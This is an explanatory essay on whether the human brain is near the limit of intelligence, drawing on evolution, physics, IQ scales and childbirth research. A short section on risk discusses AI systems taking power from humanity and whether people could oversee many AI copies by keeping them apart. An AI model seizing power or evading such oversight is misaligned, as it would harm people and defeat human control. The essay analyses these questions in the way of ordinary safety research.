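# Is the human brain near the limit of intelligence? What evolution, physics and differences between people show

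## What it would mean for the human brain to be near a limit

An adult human brain holds about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres. It uses about 20 watts, around a fifth of the body's power at rest. People with brains like this, working together over many generations, have built particle accelerators and the city of Tokyo, and no other species has done anything comparable. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since at least the 1960s about how much better a mind could be. Many think it could be far better, and much of the concern about very capable AI depends on that belief. Fewer think that people may already be close to some limit, or that nobody has good grounds for an opinion.

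"Intelligence" here means success across many cognitive tasks, such as planning, learning, explaining, proving theorems and persuading people. Joseph Carlsmith uses the word in much this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith grants that such abilities differ in many ways, but argues that one system can still be more intelligent than another, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses also differ in many ways. Because this definition is based on results, a system that succeeds through raw speed or a huge memory scores as well as one that succeeds through insight.

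"Headroom" is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible under a stated set of constraints. This distance depends heavily on which constraints are chosen.

### Three ceilings

The biological ceiling is the best that a brain made of neurons, grown and fed by a human body, could do. One constraint is signal speed, since nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, that brain cannot be much more than 60 centimetres across. A human neck could not support a head that large, so other limits must apply at smaller sizes. *The Limits of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, addresses this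 version of the question: whether physics limits how far neuron-based intelligence can evolve, in people or in any other animal.

The physical ceiling is the best that any device could do with a given amount of matter, energy and time under the laws of physics. For example, light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to travel a metre, so no signal can cross a metre-wide machine faster than that. Real machines may stop improving well below this ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of that chip. Training data may also run out in fields where people have written little down.

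A task ceiling is the best result that any amount of intelligence could achieve on a task. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling. Two careful players always draw, so a ten-year-old who has learned the game need never lose, whoever the opponent is. Harder tasks have ceilings too. Ord observes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured the other side, and might fail to predict a chaotic system.

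People can be close to one of these limits and far from another. Evolution might have brought the brain close to the best that neurons can do, but left it far below what other materials allow. Similarly, a person's perfect play at noughts and crosses doesn't show how much room there is to improve at chemistry.

### The argument for headroom

Carlsmith gives the usual case in a few sentences. Set out in steps, with one addition, it runs:

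1. The human brain is the product of specific constraints, among them its number of cells, its energy supply, the speed of its signals and the need to fit inside a skull.
2. Those constraints do not bind machines, or bind them much more loosely.
3. People differ widely in what they can do, although their brains are nearly alike.
4. So abilities well above those of the best human are possible.

Carlsmith writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit" and thinks it very likely that systems free of the brain's constraints could reason and learn much better. He mentions the differences between people only briefly, alongside the differences between species and the success of machines at arithmetic and games. The argument here adds that human brains are nearly alike, which is the main support for its third step. If small physical differences between two people go with large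 differences in what they achieve, a deliberate redesign might achieve a good deal more.

Neither line of support is complete, because a constraint limits ability only if loosening it would have increased ability, and this has to be shown for each constraint. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this issue for speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He called a human mind that was only faster "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind.

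Wide differences in intelligence between people don't by themselves show that much higher intelligence is possible. Marks on an easy exam may range from 40 to 100 per cent, even though no one can score above 100. Likewise, most people could fall well short of a limit that the most able have almost reached. To infer that there is room above the current human range, we would need to know what causes the differences and whether the same causes could raise intelligence beyond that range.

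The belief is older than these arguments for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A critic had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Good was assuming that there is no limit just above the human level. Vinge assumed much the same when he saw "little doubt" that more capable machines would soon follow the first to equal people. The philosopher David Chalmers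 stated the assumption explicitly in a 2010 analysis of the singularity, writing that human processing is, on the face of it, unlikely to be close to the limit of what physics permits.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ways in which hardware and software could outdo neurons. It also suggests that even biological minds could be smarter than ours. Bostrom calls humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). The idea is that the first species to cross that threshold takes over the planet long before evolution can improve on it. This is a good reason to think humans are just above the threshold for civilisation, but it doesn't show how far that threshold is from the limit of intelligence.

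Popular accounts tend not to separate these points. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, attributes the human level of intelligence to slow neurons and to the limit the birth canal places on skull size. It also says that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a mouse. This makes the human range narrow, whereas the third step above needs it to be wide. Both can be true, since a range can be narrow compared with the distance to a mouse and wide in its practical effects. But it matters which comparison an author has in mind, because the comparison with a mouse is evidence about the room below people.

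### Doubts about the distance

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agrees that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than the biological limits on brains. Walsh expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but questions how far they could go. Complex systems, Walsh argues, often run into limits that nobody could predict from the laws of physics. For example, Dunbar's number, which is based on a link between the size of primates' brains and the size of their social groups, caps the stable relationships in a human group at between 100 and 250. Intelligence may have a similar limit, but Walsh sees no reason to suppose that people are at or close to it, or that it lies far above them.

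Machines could improve forever without passing a fixed level, so endless improvement would not settle whether the human brain is near a limit either. For example, if each generation gains half as much as the one before (50 per cent of the starting level, then 25, then 12.5), the total never quite reaches double the starting level.

The first two steps of the argument are a fair answer to Walsh on limits that come from neurons, because they name particular obstacles that machines do not face. They are a much weaker answer on limits that every thinker would share. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case, and many others become unmanageable on any hardware as they grow.

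*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post that its author labels "free speculation", develops this second kind of limit. Extracting knowledge from data takes some minimum amount of computation, and the brain's method might already be close to that minimum. If so, better algorithms would help little. The author still expects machines to end up with far more "cognitive force", because engineers can run them faster and give them more memory and data.

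François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further and defines intelligence as efficiency. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is the rate at which a mind turns experience into general skill. In his view, improving it is like making a ball rounder, and humans are already quite close to the bound. He treats speed and memory as separate advantages, which people can largely get from computers and notebooks. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but cannot help its owner think about all 500 at once, which some problems require.

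Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Someone who defines it by results can agree with Chollet about efficiency and still expect a lot of room for improvement beyond the human brain. The remaining factual question is how much extra speed, size and memory would improve results, and on which tasks.

### What an IQ score measures

IQ is the most familiar scale for comparing people's intelligence, but it is poorly suited to showing how widely they differ, because test publishers set the spread of scores. A publisher gives a set of problems to a large sample of people, ranks their results, and assigns numbers so that the average is 100 and the scores follow a bell curve. The unit of spread is the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the distance of a typical person from the average. Publishers set one SD at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and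 115. About 98 per cent score below 130, which is two SDs above the average, and about one person in 740 reaches 145.

An IQ score is thus a rank within a population. Someone with a score of 150 does not have one and a half times as much of anything as someone with 100. A two-metre man, by contrast, would still be two metres tall if nobody else were alive. On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 belongs to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number now living, so "a machine with an IQ of 200" describes a rank in a population that does not exist. The performance needed for an average score also changes. Performance on the tests rose over the last century, a change called the Flynn effect, but as Walsh notes, this rise is visible only after removing the normalisation built into the scores.

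The same goes for the spread. If differences in ability halved, publishers would re-standardise their tests and the SD would still be 15 points. The SD therefore cannot show whether the human range is wide or narrow, though researchers have tried to build absolute scales that could.

Ord describes a related difficulty with machines. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength: a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady pace, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions of their progress are correct, so calling a mind "ten times as intelligent" as a person has no meaning unless the author says what is being measured.

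### Why the answer matters for risk

Carlsmith's report is about existential catastrophe, particularly AI systems permanently taking power from humanity. The amount of headroom above human intelligence affects how large an advantage such systems could gain. Whether they would use that advantage against people depends on their objectives and on how developers train and deploy them, and a high ceiling on intelligence is not evidence either way.

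AI could be dangerous even if it could never become vastly more intelligent than humans. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. It cites the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

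How good a mind could be is a separate question from how much a better mind could achieve. The returns to ability, meaning the achievement gained from each further step in ability, may be large at some points and small at others. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, even though people often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.

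The source of a machine's advantage might also matter for control. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that if machines surpass people mainly through speed, memory and copying, and each one thinks at roughly a human level, people have a better chance of checking their work and confining them. A commenter replied that a large group of such machines would be as hard to oversee as a single superior mind. The author agreed about groups that interact freely for a long time, but said operators could keep the copies apart and still get useful work from each.

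## Evolutionary theory: why natural selection may stop short of the best possible brain

Natural selection makes a gene variant more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring, or help more relatives with the same variant to survive. Biologists call this combined measure inclusive fitness, or just fitness. Selection favours intelligence only when it raises fitness. A variant that makes people more intelligent will disappear if it also leaves them with fewer surviving children. Protection against malaria, if strong enough, will make a variant spread even if it also makes people slightly less intelligent. Selection could therefore stop improving the brain long before reaching the best possible one.

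### Where one more watt stops paying

The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy but makes up only about 2 per cent of its mass. According to *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70 per cent of the body's energy use at rest. Energy used by the brain is not available for fighting infection or sustaining a pregnancy.

If one more watt for the immune system would add more offspring than the last watt used by the brain, variants that move energy from the brain to immunity will spread. As they do, each further watt for immunity adds fewer offspring and each watt taken from the brain loses more, until the gain and the loss are equal. The reverse happens if an extra watt would add more offspring in the brain. At the balance point, a larger brain might still think better, but the extra energy it needs would add more offspring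 if used elsewhere in the body.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an animal's thinking comes in units that each use one watt. Together, the units add 0.8 times the square root of their number in surviving offspring, so each unit adds less than the one before. The energy each unit needs also reduces the number of surviving offspring by 0.10. The last column shows what happens if food becomes easier to find and this loss falls to 0.08 per unit.

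| Units of thinking | Benefit in offspring | Net gain at a cost of 0.10 per unit | Net gain at a cost of 0.08 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 36 | 4.8 | 1.20 | 1.92 |

At the higher cost, selection settles on 16 units, although an animal with 36 would get 50% more benefit from its thinking. At the lower cost, which is one fifth less, the optimum rises by more than half, to 25 units. (The slope of the benefit curve at *n* units is 0.4/√*n*, and setting this equal to the cost *c* gives *n* = (0.4/*c*)².)

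That result depends on the shape of the curve. If the benefit stopped rising at 16 units, perhaps because the animal could already outwit all its prey, the optimum would stay at 16 even if food were easier to get. So the fact that brains use a lot of energy does not by itself show that more readily available energy would have led to better ones.

Breeding experiments with guppies, a small tropical fish, suggest that the brain competes for energy with some organs but not all. Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, bred lines of guppies for large and small brains, then transplanted scales between fish and observed how strongly their bodies rejected them. The large-brained fish had weaker innate immunity, the body's fast general defence, but the slower defence that learns from past infections was unaffected. Kotrschal,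 Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, compared lines whose relative brain size differed by 12 per cent and found that the large-brained fish lived 22 per cent shorter lives under benign conditions. But Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, looked for a similar drawback in males' sexual traits and found none.

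### What growing brains reveal about the value of thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to human ancestry. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20, the brain might shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. Or the brain might grow, because of what economists call the Jevons paradox. When light becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting overall.

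In the invented example, a more efficient brain can end up using more power or less. Suppose a mutation cuts the power for each unit of thinking from one watt to 0.8, which lowers the cost per unit to 0.08. With the square-root curve, the animal moves from 16 units to 25, and its brain uses 20 watts instead of 16. If the benefit stops growing at 16 units, the animal stays there and its brain needs only 12.8 watts. Power use stays the same if the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount of thinking, because the extra thinking then uses exactly what the mutation saved. That case is the boundary between the two outcomes.

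Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, which would mean that human ancestors' brains grew even as they got more thinking from each unit of energy. He infers that better thinking kept adding to fitness, and that larger brains kept adding to thinking. Food that was easier to get, or cleverer rivals, could also have made brains grow without any gain in efficiency, but brains probably wouldn't have kept growing if extra thinking had not improved fitness. Yudkowsky says the fourfold growth gives little idea of how large the returns were.

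Yudkowsky separates the cognitive return on brain size, or how much better a larger brain thinks, from the fitness return on cognition, or how many more descendants better thinking brings. The fitness return can be small even when the cognitive return is large. John von Neumann, for example, was reputedly the cleverest person of his time but had one child. Yudkowsky suspects that brain size has levelled off in recent evolution, partly because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, but he can't tell which return fell. A larger brain might still be much better if the fitness return fell, but size alone would add little if the cognitive return did.

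Cooperation can reduce the fitness return from a larger brain. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, modelled how females divide energy between the brain, the ovaries and the rest of the body when skills stored in the brain help them obtain food. In the model, cooperation works against large brains because individuals can rely on their partners' brains and spend less energy growing their own.

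The same model raises a problem for Yudkowsky's inference. It reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage without direct selection for brain size. In the model, selection acts on the number of mature egg follicles, and brain size increases because it is genetically linked to that number. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, conclude that the large human brain could be a by-product of selection for fertility. If so, the increase in brain size might seem to be no evidence of the value of thinking.

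The conflict is smaller than it looks, because skills in the model bring in the energy that builds follicles, so thinking still helps reproduction indirectly. Human-sized brains also evolve in the model only if the returns to learning diminish slowly, which is close to what Yudkowsky inferred. The model's match with adult brain sizes is weak evidence for it, since the modellers chose some of its settings to produce that match.

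### Three ways to improve on evolution

Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg approached the question from medicine. They argue that anyone who proposes to improve a healthy human being should explain why people have not already evolved that way, and they call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They take seriously the common feeling that nature knows best, so they ask for a specific reason to expect an exception, and they describe three kinds.

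The human body evolved for life as a hunter-gatherer, and some of the trade-offs that shaped it have since changed. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal. Demands on attention have changed too. Someone watching for predators needs to notice movement at the edge of vision, while an accountant needs to ignore it for hours. An engineer far less capable than evolution might therefore still make useful adjustments, just as a driver who could never design a car can fit tyres for icy roads.

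This reason applies only where the original trade-off is known. It doesn't automatically apply to stimulants that keep people awake, because sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands its other functions.

Natural selection favours traits that increase the number of descendants, but people also want things that don't. Contraception is the plainest example. People today also value advanced mathematics, which did little for a hunter-gatherer's fitness. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that people can program computers at all with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows and to outwit one another. He sees it as a sign of poor design that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, though he concedes that this is an impression from long reading in psychology and that no single study establishes it.

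**Designs out of evolution's reach.** In an updated version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, divide this reason into three:

- Some materials are unavailable to living things. Animals could probably never have evolved fast silicon chips, however useful such chips might have been.
- Evolution can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. The human appendix may be an example: having none might be best, but a slightly smaller one is more prone to infection.
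- Good variants take time to spread. One that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or more than 200,000 years, to go from one in 10,000 to half the population.

These reasons concern different ceilings. Plentiful food and safe surgery might allow better brains made of neurons, which suggests that people are below the biological ceiling. Silicon suggests that the physical ceiling is higher than the biological one, but the lack of silicon in brains does not explain every human weakness. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if evolution could have produced the same ability without silicon, its absence still needs explaining. For example, if neurons could store long lists perfectly, the lack of silicon would not explain why people forget items on them.

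The challenge works well for identifying where improvement is possible, but it gives no estimate of how much. Bostrom and Sandberg designed it for modest medical changes rather than for entirely new kinds of mind.

### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom's remark that humans are probably the stupidest species able to start a technological civilisation rests on a separate argument, about timing. The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* explains it. Intelligence in the human lineage rose gradually over about 5 million years until it was high enough for civilisation. Civilisation then developed so fast that evolution had almost no time to raise it further. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, roughly a quarter of one per cent of those 5 million years. People who find themselves in a civilisation should therefore expect to be only just clever enough to have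 built one.

The weak point is the assumption that civilisation came soon after people became able to build it. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If people then were already capable of farming and writing, something else delayed civilisation, such as an unstable climate, small populations or a lack of accumulated knowledge.

The length of the delay matters because genetic variants take time to spread. That time is inversely proportional to the variant's advantage, so one that raised fitness by 1 per cent would take about 920 generations, or a little over 20,000 years, to spread as far as described above. That is longer than the time since farming began. Over 200,000 years, though, many such variants could have spread if greater intelligence had raised fitness that much. If they did not, people may have been at the point where the benefits and drawbacks of greater intelligence balanced,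 possibly well above the minimum needed for civilisation.

*Technically Exists* finds it unlikely that the least intelligence needed for civilisation would also be the most that physics allows. This is reasonable, since nothing known connects the two levels. The same inference is weaker for the limit on biological brains. Only one lineage has built a technological civilisation in more than 500 million years of animal life. We would expect this if the threshold were close to the best that animal brains can do, but also if high intelligence were possible and its benefits rarely outweighed its drawbacks.

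### The case that people are already near the limit

Evolution has had a very long time to improve the older parts of the body, and some now have little room for improvement. Rod cells in the eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Neurons are also ancient, so selection has probably already made most of the large, easy improvements to how they work. Language and abstract reasoning are much younger, so they are more likely to have room for improvement. But if the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, as some neuroscientists think, even these abilities may depend on a design that evolution has refined for tens of millions of years.

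The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects more broadly that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and that different animals have different mixtures. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He says an engineer who improves one ability must give up some of another, so a mind that does everything will do nothing especially well. Kelly adds that every known physical quantity is finite, so intelligence must have a limit too, and he asks why humans can't already be at it.

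The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the objection in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready, which prove that a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others, when every possible problem counts equally. Instead of relying on the proof itself, Hoel proposes a looser principle, that adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that could outlive bacteria in deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas, which nobody could build even though we can describe it.

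Part of Hoel's 2017 essay is out of date. It cited the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another. In a later note, Hoel accepts that single systems now perform well across many tasks, and he expects AI of human-level generality in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

The theorems are a poor guide to the limits of useful intelligence because they give every possible problem equal weight. Almost all of those problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them. A method can do worse on all of them and still be better at everything that matters to people. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that people outperform lizards on a huge variety of problems, whatever the theorems imply. The reader added that there may be a point at which every gain requires a loss, but people could be far short of it.

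The blogger Kaura replied to both men in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that the trade-offs people face come largely from having a body. A human brain has to run on scarce food, fit through a birth canal and manage a social life. A machine has none of these constraints, so it could devote more of its resources to reasoning.

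A mind with a larger budget of resources can exceed the limits that trade-offs place on a mind with a smaller budget. Suppose memory and reasoning share 20 units of some resource. A mind could give all 20 to memory only by having no reasoning at all. A mind with 40 units would still have to divide them, but it could give 20 to each and be as good at both as the smaller mind could be at either.

Kaura also points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. This seems to conflict with Hoel's view that abilities compete, but doesn't by itself refute it. Households that spend more on housing often spend more on cars too, because some have more money, even though each has to choose between the two. Similarly, there may be trade-offs within each brain while some brains have more resources overall. But if so, most people are not at the boundary, since others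 with the same basic design are better at mental tasks in general. The most able people could still be close to it.

More resources would not remove every trade-off. A bigger machine has longer connections, so signals take longer to cross it. Kelly may also be right that specialised systems will always beat general ones at their own tasks. But he agrees that machines already exceed people at arithmetic and at recalling text, and he expects them to surpass people in many other abilities. He mainly objects to the idea of one mind that is better at everything, and a set of specialised machines could far outperform people on each task without such a mind.

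## Evidence from childbirth and energy use

The usual popular explanations for why human intelligence stops where it does are the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses. Anthropologists have tested whether either one limited the brain, and the case for the birth canal has weakened considerably since 2012.

### The obstetrical dilemma

In a 1960 article, *Tools and Human Evolution*, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright favoured a compact pelvis, but a growing brain needed a wide opening through it. Washburn suggested that human ancestors resolved this conflict by giving birth earlier, while the baby's head could still pass, and that this is why human newborns are so helpless. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler report in *Take it to the limit* (2023) that a human newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's,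 compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates.

Washburn wrote mainly about the shortening of the hipbone, but later researchers turned his idea into a claim about the width of the pelvis. With each step a walker balances on one leg, and the pelvis tends to drop on the unsupported side. The abductor muscles at the side of the hip hold it level. If the hip joints were further apart, the body's weight would pull on a longer lever, so the abductors would have to work harder and each step would use more energy.

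Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, questioned whether human pregnancy is short. ("Altriciality" means helplessness at birth.) Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and 37 or 38 in gorillas and orangutans. In a comparison of 21 primate species, it was 37 days longer than the mother's body weight would predict. Human newborns' brains are 47 per cent larger than those of newborn gorillas, and seem undeveloped mostly because adult human brains are so large.

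Dunsworth and colleagues also calculated how much wider the birth canal would have to be for a baby to be born with 40 per cent of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is. They estimated that such a brain would measure 640 cubic centimetres, compared with 350 to 400 in a real newborn, and that the canal would need to be less than 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range among women today. The increase is small because width grows only with the cube root of volume, so doubling a head's volume makes it just 26 per cent wider. They may have overestimated the extra width, since 40 per cent of a typical adult brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres is only 540.

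### Wider hips and the cost of walking

Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015) tested the lever model in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*. They measured how much oxygen 41 fit young adults used on a treadmill, and scanned the hips of 26 of them. Women and men used almost the same energy to walk (2.19 and 2.14 joules per kilogram of body weight for each metre) and to run (3.49 and 3.48). Hip width accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation between people in the energy used for walking and less than 1 per cent for running, and chance could easily have produced either figure. The abductors used about a third more energy in women, but they account for only about 6 per cent of the energy used in walking.

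The scans also showed that a wider birth canal doesn't require wider hips. The lower opening of the pelvic canal was 12.8 centimetres across in women and 11.3 in men, but the distance between their hip joints was almost the same, at 17.6 and 17.2 centimetres. Women's thigh bones have smaller heads, which leaves more room between the joints.

This was a small study of recreational runners, who walked on a level treadmill and carried nothing. Women in hunter-gatherer societies often walk 5 kilometres or more a day with heavy loads. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, add that evolution would long ago have removed most pelvic shapes that made walking difficult, so hip width should have little effect in healthy runners. They cite a reanalysis of the same data in which the women's energy use rose slightly with hip width. They also reanalysed a computer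 model's estimates of hip-muscle energy use for 348 walks by 23 women and again found a small rise.

Simulations can include hips wider than any living person's. Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, started with recordings of ten adults walking and built a model of each person's muscles. They then moved the hip joints 20 or 40 per cent further apart or closer together. In the wider models the abductors worked harder but some other muscles worked less, and the total stayed within the normal range of differences between people. They report a similar result from Stansfield, Egner and colleagues (2026). In the simulations in *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, hips 20 per cent wider increased the energy used in walking by about 1 per cent.

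The treadmill study could not have detected an effect that small. Hip width in its sample had a standard deviation of about 3 per cent, and by this estimate a difference of that size would change the energy used in walking by less than 0.2 per cent. The energy used had a standard deviation of about 14 per cent. The original finding and the reanalysis are therefore compatible, and wider hips probably do make walking take very slightly more energy.

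Fatigue might matter more than total energy. Katya Stansfield told the University of Vienna that abductors that work harder at every step could tire sooner over long distances, even if the whole body uses hardly any more energy. Neither the treadmill tests nor the simulations measured endurance, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Why births are still difficult

If wider hips are only a slight disadvantage, it is puzzling that women have not evolved larger birth canals, since obstructed labour can kill both mother and child. The best current explanation involves the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle and connective tissue that closes the bottom of the pelvis and supports the organs above it. Grunstra and colleagues cite medical studies in which women with larger canals had more prolapse and incontinence, even among those who had never given birth. Canal size is only a minor risk factor today,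 but without modern medicine these disorders could be disabling or fatal. Fischer and Stansfield reached the same conclusion in a 2026 review summarised by the KLI, an Austrian research institute.

In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) compared the pelves of three adult Neanderthals with those of 112 modern people. The regions that matter for birth were very similar in the females of both groups, while the regions that matter for walking differed. They infer that for several hundred thousand years the main conflict has been between childbirth and the pelvic floor. Only two of the three Neanderthals were female, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the claim agrees with the research on walking.

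In 2016 the biologist Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed a "cliff-edge" model to explain why obstructed births persist. Larger newborns survive better and a narrower birth canal gives the mother a firmer pelvic floor, so evolutionary fitness rises gradually as the head gets larger relative to the canal. Once the head is too large to pass, fitness drops abruptly. Because heads and canals vary, even a population with the best possible average fit will have some obstructed births.

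In an example with invented numbers, the spare room at birth follows a bell curve, and a birth fails whenever there is none. Each standard deviation added to the average room also leads to the loss of five children in every hundred, through smaller babies and weaker pelvic floors. If the average is 1.5 standard deviations, 6.7 births in a hundred fail and the total loss is 14.2. The total falls to 12.3 at 2 standard deviations and rises again to 13.1 at 2.5. Selection would keep the average near 2, with about two births in every hundred still obstructed.

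Grunstra and colleagues acknowledge that this argument comes from a model, not direct observation. Genetic evidence gives some support to the idea of several competing pressures. Xu and colleagues (Science, 2025) searched for genetic variants that influence pelvic shape in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and related them to health data. Zollikofer and colleagues say the results support the view that the pelvis is a compromise between the demands of childbirth, walking, the pelvic floor and temperature control.

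Difficult births are not limited to large-brained animals that walk upright. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborns' heads with their mothers' birth canals across 29 primate species. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but bushbabies, patas monkeys and squirrel monkeys have tighter ones. A newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the bony opening, and in one captive colony 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. Small primates tend to have tight fits mainly because their birth canals are small relative to the mother's body. So a tight fit in humans doesn't show that intelligence has reached a limit.

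### Does the mother's energy supply end pregnancy?

Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the newborn's brain is limited instead by how much energy the mother can supply. Over many weeks, most people can use energy at no more than about 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate. By the sixth month, a pregnant woman is using about twice her resting rate. In the data they used, her energy use then levelled off while the fetus's needs kept growing. They argue that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply, and that she probably could not sustain even one more month of pregnancy.

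The levelling-off came from a single study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues combined 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries and found that, on average, mothers' energy use rose steadily until birth. In four of the studies, energy use passed the proposed ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate by the 36th week. It varied a good deal from study to study, while the length of pregnancy varied little. They calculated that a typical fetus would have to reach 4.9 kilograms to push its mother over the ceiling, but the average newborn in these studies weighed 3.35 kilograms. Mothers can also supply enough energy for twins.

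Breastfeeding uses more energy than pregnancy. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* places the peak of a mother's energy use during breastfeeding, which suggests that she has some energy to spare before birth. Support is mixed for a broader version of the hypothesis, that the energy a mother can supply early in her offspring's life limits how large its brain can become. A 2013 review, *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, considers it well supported for apes and humans. But *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that, across species, a mother's metabolic rate does not predict the length of pregnancy or her newborn's brain size.

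### Most of the brain grows after birth

Even a firm limit on the size of a newborn's head would not determine the size of the adult brain, because the brain keeps growing after birth. A human brain grows by a factor of 3.6, from about 375 cubic centimetres at birth to about 1,350 in adulthood. A chimpanzee's brain grows by a factor of 2.5. If human brains grew only that much, adults would have about 940 cubic centimetres. The extra growth adds about 400 cubic centimetres without a wider birth canal, and growth by a factor of four would bring the total to 1,500. No other placental mammal's brain grows as much after birth, according to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*.

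A narrow birth canal can still affect the adult brain indirectly. When more of the brain's growth is delayed until after birth, the child is helpless for longer and needs food, carrying and protection. At some point a larger brain might not be worth the extra care. But that limit would depend on how much care adults could provide, so grandparents, fathers and other helpers could raise it.

The birth canal may even have encouraged intelligence. Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd modelled a cycle in which helpless infants need clever parents, clever parents need large brains, and large brains force earlier births, which make infants more helpless still. Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, objects that the cycle could have run the other way. When the model started from something like an early human ancestor, with a brain of about 365 cubic centimetres, it was about as likely to end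 with small brains and long pregnancies as with large brains and early births. Piantadosi and Kidd say only that their model shows such a runaway process is possible.

### Feeding a large brain

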